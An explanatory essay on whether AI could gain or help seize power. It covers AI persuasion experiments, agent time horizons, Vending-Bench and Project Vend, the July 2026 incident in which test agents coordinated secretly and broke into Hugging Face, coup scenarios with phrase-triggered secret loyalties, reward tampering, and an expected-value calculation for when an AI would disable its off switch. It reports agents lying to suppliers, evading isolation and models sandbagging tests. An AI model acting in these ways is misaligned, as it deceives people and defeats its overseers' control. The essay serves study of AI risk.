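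TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of its own, made a similar mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game once it retained its reasoning and could compress the conversation. No frontier model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

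The standard score is therefore better for comparing models, but the higher score may be a better guide to what people can do with Astra today. The Provider Adapter manages memory and contains no hints about the games, unlike the harnesses the foundation had worried about. In early tests, one specially designed harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but left it at 0 on another.

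With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Outside a game, learning from fewer actions could matter more than cost, because each experiment may take months or alert an opponent.

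Astra's notes record the positions of objects, the rules it has inferred and the moves it plans. In a separate test that allowed it to run its own code, it wrote a small program to predict the movements of patrolling guards, and another to check those predictions against what it saw. This is much stronger evidence for steps 2, 3 and 5 working together than the earlier tests of causal reasoning provided, because Astra had to work out for itself what mattered.

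The games are still far simpler than the world. ARC Prize says that their goals are fixed and that they are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, and a player who loses can usually start again.

### Can AI out-argue professional persuaders?

People are harder to work out than a game because they can disagree, lie or leave. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations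 typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, people who had come in the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The persuaders had strong incentives, and the best in the expert groups could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

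| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

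The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

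Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems' inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants largely couldn't tell them apart. An AI could therefore use falsehoods without losing much influence, at least until somebody checked them.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

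Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. To change public opinion permanently, a system might have to keep talking to people, in which case feedback and access to them would matter as much as eloquence. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

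The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than either the AI or the debaters, and humans may compare better with AI in speech than in text. The experiments barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because supporting a policy or giving a few pence to charity isn't obviously against anyone's interests.

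For step 4, the result supports the argument from speed and numbers more than the idea that an AI would find a single sentence that would control somebody, because at human speed the AI was only as good as a coached champion.

### How long can AI keep working toward a goal?

Most plans that would give anyone power take months, much longer than a conversation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled human rather than the AI. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

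By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find the horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can manage and tasks that are too long for it. If a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, the results give only a lower limit.

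A model with a long horizon can still fail often at plans with many stages. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each as hard as a task at the model's horizon, which it completes half the time. If failures are independent and the model can't correct them, it will complete the plan once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it can notice a failure and try each stage up to five times, it will succeed about 73 percent of the time.

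Running a business is a better test of prediction and steering than a single long task. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But its results varied greatly. In one run, it wrongly concluded that a delivery had failed and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

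Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, though it was good at finding unusual products. With newer models and better tools for tracking costs and stock, the shop later stopped losing money in most weeks. Most of Claude's early mistakes were therefore fairly ordinary, and its managers could correct them.

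In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year after being told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It lied to suppliers about its other offers and promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it. The simulation had no courts or angry customers to punish such behaviour, so the profit may overstate what the same strategy would earn in the real world. But the agent had become better at steering toward its assigned goal, partly by using methods its owners would probably not have chosen.

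### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did something similar outside a simulation. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their computer security skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

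In August, the research groups METR and Redwood published their own reports on the results alongside OpenAI's. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody had set a break-in at another company as the goal. But understanding the scoring system can help an agent score higher, so the agents may have treated the break-in as a step toward a better score. Any account of their motives is an inference, because the reasons an AI writes down do not necessarily explain what it does.

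The incident is evidence that present systems can coordinate and act against a real organisation without anyone planning it, which bears on step 4. It is weaker evidence about long-range steering, because the agents were in a test that called for hacking skills, the attack lasted three days, and people identified its source a week after it ended. Getting into one company's computers is also much easier than keeping control of something after its owners notice.

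### What would it take to test the rest?

Researchers could fill many of the gaps in this evidence with existing AI. They could test causal forecasts in Freeciv, see whether a year of conversations changes opinions permanently, or have an AI run a business against competitors who use equally good AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters, which will make its comparison more reliable.

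Testing how far AI could surpass the best humans is harder. Equal scores in forecasting could mean that AI and superforecasters are both close to the best possible performance, or that AI is about to move well ahead. A perfect score is an unrealistic standard. If half the questions in a tournament were as random as a fair coin toss, even an ideal forecaster would average a Brier score of at least 0.125, where 0 is perfect, and nobody knows how much of world politics is that random. Only a much better forecaster could show how much room for improvement was left, and if none appeared, it might be because nobody had built one yet.

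The largest untested claim is that a superintelligence could combine all five steps in the real world, against people who knew what it was doing and were trying to stop it. Researchers can test parts of this in simulations, but a simulation contains only the defences and opportunities its designers thought of. A full test would require a superintelligence with real access to money, computers and people, and if the claim were true, those running the test might be unable to end the test.

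## How could people misuse such a system?

A person who directs an AI can supply much of what the AI lacks. A president already commands an army, a police force and a tax office, so an AI working for him would not have to build or steal them. Misuse could therefore become dangerous before any AI could carry out all five steps on its own.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks what a ruler could do with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his name for the millions of AI copies he described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. When it comes to seizing power, he worries mainly about governments and large companies, because anyone who tries has to overcome everyone else. With small groups, he worries more about destruction than about seizing power, since destruction may take only one weapon that is hard to defend against.

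Amodei describes four tools that such a ruler might use:

- Millions or billions of armed drones could fight without human pilots. An AI on each drone would control it, and a more powerful AI would coordinate them all. They could defeat other armies or follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance software could read everyone's communications, which would cost surprisingly little once somebody had obtained them. It could then list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so.
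- Propaganda could come from a personal AI that gets to know its user over years and gradually changes his opinions.
- A strategic adviser could plan diplomacy, war and research. Amodei calls it a "virtual Bismarck", after Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who used diplomacy and three short wars to unify Germany in 1871.

He writes that the adviser could optimise the other three tools and would probably invent more. Suppose a president refuses to leave office, and dockworkers plan a strike to force him out. Surveillance shows that most of them follow two organisers and care mainly about wages. The adviser predicts that arresting the organisers would spread the strike, while a pay rise would satisfy half the workers. So it recommends the pay rise, gets the workers' personal AIs to raise doubts about the organisers, and sends drones only to the docks where people still walk out. It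 learns what worked from the next day's messages and changes the plan. In terms of the five steps, surveillance provides the observations and the feedback, drones and propaganda are ways of acting, and the adviser infers causes, predicts and plans.

All of this is a forecast. The claim about propaganda goes furthest beyond the evidence. Amodei thinks propaganda could brainwash many or most people, but the effects in the persuasion experiments mostly faded. However, those experiments did not test an AI that talks to someone every day for years.

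### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse powerful AI, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI are second. Their laws restrict the use of armies and intelligence agencies against their own citizens, but the new tools need so few operators that a small group might get around those laws. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres are third, since their governments could seize the computers. AI companies are last. They have the computers, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

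This order also suits Amodei's business, because his company works for the US military and he wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his argument about China strange because he concedes that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's use of AI, yet uses the threat to justify developing American weapons.

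The objection is a good one for repression inside China, since American drones would not protect anybody in Beijing from the police. Amodei's other reason is that a state with much better AI could conquer its rivals. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a democracy without such weapons would be in danger, though he also acknowledges that having them would put it in danger from its own leaders.

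### Why a coup needs people

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on television and radio and ordered soldiers not to obey them. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. If the generals had commanded obedient drones instead of conscripts, they would not have faced these refusals.

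Anyone who wants to seize a country, or keep hold of one illegally, has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers. Like a corporation's staff, these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check on power. If AI did these people's jobs, a would-be ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer of them. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Amodei similarly argues that existing autocracies can only be as cruel as the people who carry out their orders.

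A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each member has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12 percent with 20 members (0.9<sup>20</sup>) and 73 percent with three. This calculation assumes that members decide independently, but in a real coup soldiers often wait to see who is winning.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson distinguishes three ways AI could help, which he calls singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

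An AI with a singular loyalty openly obeys one person or a small group. For example, a president might commission military AI that follows his instructions even when they are illegal. Because the arrangement is visible, legislators and officers have a chance to object before the army depends on the AI.

An AI with a secret loyalty seems to serve an institution but serves somebody else. For example, an engineer might train a model to behave normally until it receives a certain phrase. An army could test the model for a year without ever using the phrase and find nothing wrong. If the developer then used this model to help train the next one, the new model might inherit the loyalty. The plot would need only a few people at one company, and no soldier would have to know about it.

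Exclusive access means a few people can use an AI far more capable than anyone else's. The head of an AI company could have a million copies search for flaws in the government's computers while the police and the courts were still using last year's model. Developers sometimes have good reasons to restrict a dangerous model, such as keeping it from criminals, but doing so also leaves its power with the people who still have access.

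The Cognitive Revolution gives a 10 percent estimate for the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. There are no past cases to calculate this from, so the estimate is a judgement about how quickly AI will improve and how well institutions will respond.

### Can a state find its enemies by reading everything?

Suppose a country has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the government. An AI reads everyone's messages and is right 99 percent of the time, about plotters and innocent people alike. It flags 990 of the plotters. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,999,000 innocent people, which is 99,990. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

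990 / (990 + 99,990) ≈ 0.01

So 99 out of every 100 people on the list are innocent, even though the detector is very accurate, because plotters are so rare.

A government can improve the list by collecting more evidence about the people on it. It might check their bank payments and then their movements. If each check is also right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the list shrinks quickly.

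| Tests that point to guilt | Plotters left on the list | Innocent people left on the list | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Messages and payments | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Messages, payments and movements | 970 | 10 | 99% |

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist researching a book about a coup might write about explosives, buy manuals and visit army bases, and so be flagged by all three tests. If a tenth of the innocent people on the first list are like her, about 10,000 of them remain after the third test, and only 9 percent of the people still on the list are plotters. The tests can also miss the same plotters each time, such as those who pay in cash, leave their phones at home and talk only in the woods.

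The 99 percent figure may be too high, because plotters are rare and a system would have few examples to learn from. But an AI could study the people on the list much more closely than it studied everyone else. If the government had recordings and transcripts, GPT-6 Astra could read everything those 101,000 people said in a year for about $6 million at list price.

A repressive state may not care much about false alarms. In 1937 Stalin's secret police gave each region a quota of people to shoot or send to camps, and over two years they executed about 680,000 people. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, so it could have assigned roughly one employee to each name on the list. But mass arrests are also a danger to the ruler. If loyal people go to prison as often as disloyal ones, loyalty no longer protects anybody, and joining a plot adds less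 risk.

False alarms make it hard to find a few conspirators, but they would hardly hinder a government compiling the list of dissenters that Amodei describes. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million people dislike the government. The same detector flags 1.98 million of them and only 80,000 others, so 96 percent of the names are correct after a single test. Few governments could imprison 2 million people out of 10 million, but a government could refuse them jobs, loans or passports.

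### What governments did with AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments already use AI for surveillance and war, though in all the cases below people still did much of the work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on misuse of its products, describes accounts that appeared to belong to people linked to Chinese government bodies. Some asked for help writing proposals for large systems to monitor social media. OpenAI thought these people were acting for themselves, not their institutions. The requests were also for proposals rather than working systems, and monitoring public posts is very different from reading private messages.

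OpenAI found a larger operation a few months later. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says a ChatGPT user described a campaign against the Chinese government's critics, and OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* says the campaign combined online manipulation with in-person coercion. According to CyberScoop, the campaign's staff ran thousands of fake accounts, forged documents, impersonated US officials and sent social media companies false complaints about dissidents. They used Chinese AI models for some of this.

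The operation resembles Amodei's scenario in its aims, but it employed hundreds of people, which made it expensive and vulnerable to exposure. OpenAI learned about it from what one user typed into ChatGPT.

The evidence about the United States is weaker. Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search at least one federal agency's communications for hostility to President Trump. The claim comes from two unnamed people, who said Trump appointees had told some Environmental Protection Agency managers about the monitoring. If the claim is true, the goal was close to what Amodei fears, but the targets were government employees at work, not the whole population.

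The best-documented military use of AI was in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A spokesman said AI did the initial screening of incoming data and human analysts checked the results. According to DefenseScoop, the military reportedly used Palantir's Maven system and Anthropic's Claude. DefenseScoop quotes the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

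A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at the same time, and planners may have chosen some targets long before, so this doesn't prove that anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds. But if AI keeps adding targets and the number of officers stays the same, each officer will have less time to check each target for mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven's speed in selecting targets worries many observers for similar reasons.

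The United States also used some new autonomous weapons in the war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Even so, the campaign was far from one fought by a drone army that needs no human cooperation. Nor was the AI a virtual Bismarck, because it sorted information for commanders who had already chosen the war and its aims.

### When a company refuses

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Amodei did not object to most military work. *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (borzou, 2026) quotes his statement that national security agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But he refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass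 surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal.

When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that stops contractors from using a company's products in government work. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check" to punish critics, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports.

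The dispute shows that AI companies, like soldiers, can refuse to cooperate with a government, but that refusing may achieve little. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that the ruling leaves the military free to choose another supplier, and the Arms Control Association reports that the military had already recruited OpenAI and others to take over Anthropic's role. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomes the ruling but argues that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between a company and the military. He wants Congress to pass laws instead.

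### Would rivals, strikes or bad data stop a ruler?

Other governments will have AI too, and could answer drones with drones and hacking with better computer security. Amodei agrees that this might work, but only if their AI is about as powerful as the attacker's. He worries that whoever is ahead could use their AI to help design its successor and so increase their lead. Nuclear weapons might still deter an attacker, but he suggests that AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines, or that a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear strike. He admits that such methods may be impossible.

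A balance of power between rival states protects them from each other, but it does much less to protect citizens from their own governments. Amodei compares the result to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three empires can't conquer one another but each oppresses its own people.

Rulers also depend on civilians. When right-wing rebels took Berlin in March 1920, workers across Germany went on strike and officials refused to carry out the rebels' orders. The rebels gave up within a week. AI would weaken this kind of resistance slowly, because replacing lorry drivers and electricians takes robots as well as software. But a ruler with an automated army could threaten strikers without worrying that his troops might change sides.

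Autocracies also often have poor information, because people tell the ruler what he wants to hear. In 1958 Chinese officials exaggerated the grain harvest so much that the government took grain the peasants needed to live on, which contributed to a terrible famine. An AI with satellite images of the fields could have corrected the reports. Opinions are harder to check, because people who hide their views from the neighbours will probably keep them off their phones, and the state can train a model to detect dissidents only on those it has already caught. If the model flags an apparently loyal official as disloyal, interrogating him may not show whether this is true, since innocent people also confess under torture. A list of secret dissidents may therefore be full of errors that nobody ever discovers, but this would not stop a ruler from using it.

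### Laws, shared access and AI that can refuse

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that US law stop the government from buying up the data people give to private companies and analysing it in bulk for domestic surveillance. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, even for the police. Abroad, their use would be subject to courts, legislation and senior officers, and judges might be able to switch them off. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

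These laws could make a coup harder if they take effect early enough, even though a person who is willing to stage a coup will also be willing to break them. He can't use a database that nobody has built or police drones that nobody has bought. The off switch is less dependable, since he could replace the judges or seize the switch first.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. If the legislature and the courts can use the same AI for strategic advice as the president, they are more likely to see what he is planning. But wider access also makes theft and terrorist misuse more likely, which is a reason to limit it to supervised institutions.

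Sharing the system does not protect against a secret loyalty, because every copy would have it. Outside auditors would need to examine how the developer trained the model, and an army could buy from several developers so that no single one could control all its weapons. Amodei adds that AI companies should publicly promise not to stockpile military equipment, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Anthropic has an independent trust that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Such measures help mainly if outsiders can check that a company keeps its promises.

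Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that the conscripts in Algeria provided. The AI would have to tell a real court order from a forged one, perhaps in the middle of a coup when two people claimed to be president. It might also refuse a lawful order by mistake, and the more firmly its developers had trained it to resist pressure, the harder it would be for its rightful commanders to overrule it.

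## How could people lose control of such a system, and would a system that only predicts be safer?

A ruler who misuses an AI still controls it. People could also lose control of an AI that nobody had turned against them, if training gave it a goal its developers did not intend and it then kept them from correcting it. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. The system steers events better than the people who might oppose it.
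2. Its developers can't reliably give it the goal they want, or find out which goal it has.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the system has a reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping it.
4. People give it enough access to computers, money or machines to act on its plans, and they don't stop it in time.

Of the four premises, only the one about steering comes from the five steps, and Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term strategy apply mainly to that premise. Someone who believes that a superintelligence could steer events worldwide may still expect developers to learn how to choose its goal, in which case the danger would come from the people who choose it.

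### Why training does not correct a wrong goal

An AI's predictions can be checked against what actually happens. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there is no similarly simple way to measure whether an AI is pursuing the outcome people want, at least none that the AI couldn't game. Developers instead reward behaviour they can observe and hope that it comes from the right goal.

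For example, a company might train an AI to run its customer service and reward it when complaints fall. The AI could fix the faults that customers complain about, but it could also make the complaint form hard to find. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this problem goal misspecification. The stated goal allows an interpretation nobody intended, like a loophole in a law.

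A perfectly stated goal would not be enough either. Suppose the company rewards only genuine repairs, and every repair in the training data also produces a green tick in a log. An AI that pursues repairs and one that pursues green ticks behave identically during training. Their behaviour differs only later, when the second finds that it can write ticks into the log itself. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour afterward.

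In the extreme case, called reward tampering, an AI takes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that, when an AI can do this, its best strategy for maximising reward is to seize the mechanism and then protect itself. The proof applies only to a system that aims to maximise its reward, and training on rewards may produce one with a different aim.

Training already has side effects that developers miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes language models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. They still scored about as well as other models on standard tests. These errors were an unwanted habit rather than a plan, but they show that training for one quality can change another without the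 usual tests revealing it.

### Why most goals favour resources and survival

An AI that is trying to cure a disease can't finish the job if it runs out of computers or if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to seek money and protect its own survival, even if it doesn't value either for its own sake. Researchers call such aims instrumental, because a system pursues them as a means to something else. Systems with opposite goals can share them, just as an honest dam operator and a saboteur both need to control the gates.

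An AI that has a reason to resist being shut down may still not try, because the attempt could fail. Suppose an AI will complete its task unless the staff switch it off first, and it estimates a 10 percent chance that they will. If it does nothing, it has a 90 percent chance of completing the task. If it tries to disable the switch and succeeds, it is certain to complete the task, but if it fails, the staff notice and shut it down at once. Trying is worthwhile only if the attempt has more than a 90 percent chance of working.

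Two AIs with the same goal could behave differently: one with a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tried to disable the switch would leave it alone, while one with a 99 percent chance would disable it. A weak system's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. The chance of success an AI needs before it would try also depends on how likely the staff are to shut it down. If that likelihood is 80 percent, leaving the switch alone gives the AI a 20 percent chance of staying on, so even a 21 percent chance of disabling the switch is worth taking.

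Carlsmith explains that losing control of an AI would differ from an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people containing it. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people intend, might behave well long after its release because open resistance was not yet worth the risk. It could then resist once a crisis had weakened the people watching it.

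### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021, Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and estimates how likely each is to come true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last premise refers to an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

| Premise | Probability | Probability of all premises so far |
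|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build a version that does not seek power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
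| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percent. Carlsmith gives only 40 percent to the third premise because he distinguishes two standards of safety. He thinks it would be very hard to build a capable system that never sought power in any situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers could get a long way by penalising every visible attempt to gain power during training.

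A trillion-dollar failure would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects people to see smaller failures first and take warning from them, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid one that large. He is less optimistic about the most careless companies, because their rivals will be under pressure to copy them.

The permanent defeat of humanity would be far worse than the damage of six hurricanes, so Carlsmith puts the fifth premise, that failures would go that far, at 40 percent. The United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents at home and abroad, and scientists have largely avoided cloning people. Carlsmith suggests that a frightening enough AI failure might likewise lead to worldwide bans on certain systems. But he also thinks this response could fail, for instance if AI had automated so much AI research that new systems arrived faster than people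 could react.

The overall probability of catastrophe changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. If the probability that the damage grows into permanent loss of power is 80 percent instead of 40, the overall probability doubles to 10.3 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the overall probability falls to 2.6 percent. Even if this premise were certain, the overall probability would reach only 12.8 percent, because the other premises would still be uncertain.

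In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Doubling the probability of one premise would produce such a figure, but so would smaller increases in several. For example, raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent would give 10.4 percent. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood.

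Multiplying probabilities can give too low an estimate. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower total. Ten premises at 90 percent each give only 35 percent. In 2023, a panel of superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, but gave 25 percent to the trillion dollars of damage, 5 percent to permanent loss of power and 40 percent to the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. Their figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent.

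Carlsmith's total is also a lower bound on the risk he was trying to estimate, because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. It doesn't include misuse.

### Near-certain disaster or too little evidence?

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their claim assumes the system is built, so the fairest comparison is with Carlsmith's last four premises, whose probabilities multiply to about 10 percent. To reach 95 percent, those four probabilities would have to average almost 99 percent. Part of the gap may come from differences in the systems they consider, since Carlsmith's need to surpass people only at some tasks that confer power.

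The rest of the disagreement is largely about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be possible in principle to aim an AI at the right goal, but hard. They argue that greater ability does not correct a wrong goal, which is a good reason to think the right one will not appear by itself. But we can't infer from this how often developers who worked hard on the problem would fail, or how large a mistake people could survive, so we can't use it to choose between a probability of 40 percent and one of 99 percent.

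According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts published in February, for people to lose control of an AI, it would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and conditions that let it do so. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, the report notes that experts disagree greatly about how likely this is, and that some call it implausible.

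The report gives reasons to doubt people's knowledge of all three. In experiments, models have sometimes underperformed on tests of their abilities, which could make them look less capable than they are. Models can also behave differently in training and in use, and researchers can't yet give numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. As for conditions, a few models already support services in health care, finance and education that affect billions of people. If such a model turns out to have a serious fault, withdrawing it would disrupt every service that relies on it.

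Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that do not work or cause harm, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected. The calculation about the off switch makes this worse, because a system waiting until people could no longer switch it off would produce reassuring evidence in the meantime.

### Losing control when no single system is steering

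*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People deliberately influence these institutions, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work to function, so they have had to keep people alive and willing to cooperate.

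In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received close to 60 percent of the economy's output for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because her own work is useful enough to somebody that she gets paid for it. If AI did all these jobs more cheaply, money would no longer flow mainly to workers.

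The same change would affect governments. A general strike would soon bankrupt a government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on workers. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes and workers paid only 5 percent, the government could ignore the strike.

People could lose control of such a system without anyone wanting that to happen. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers find fewer qualified people and turn to AI sooner. Companies that profit from the change can spend the money influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process.

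In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable, perhaps because the government pays everyone an income, but AI makes a growing share of the decisions. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

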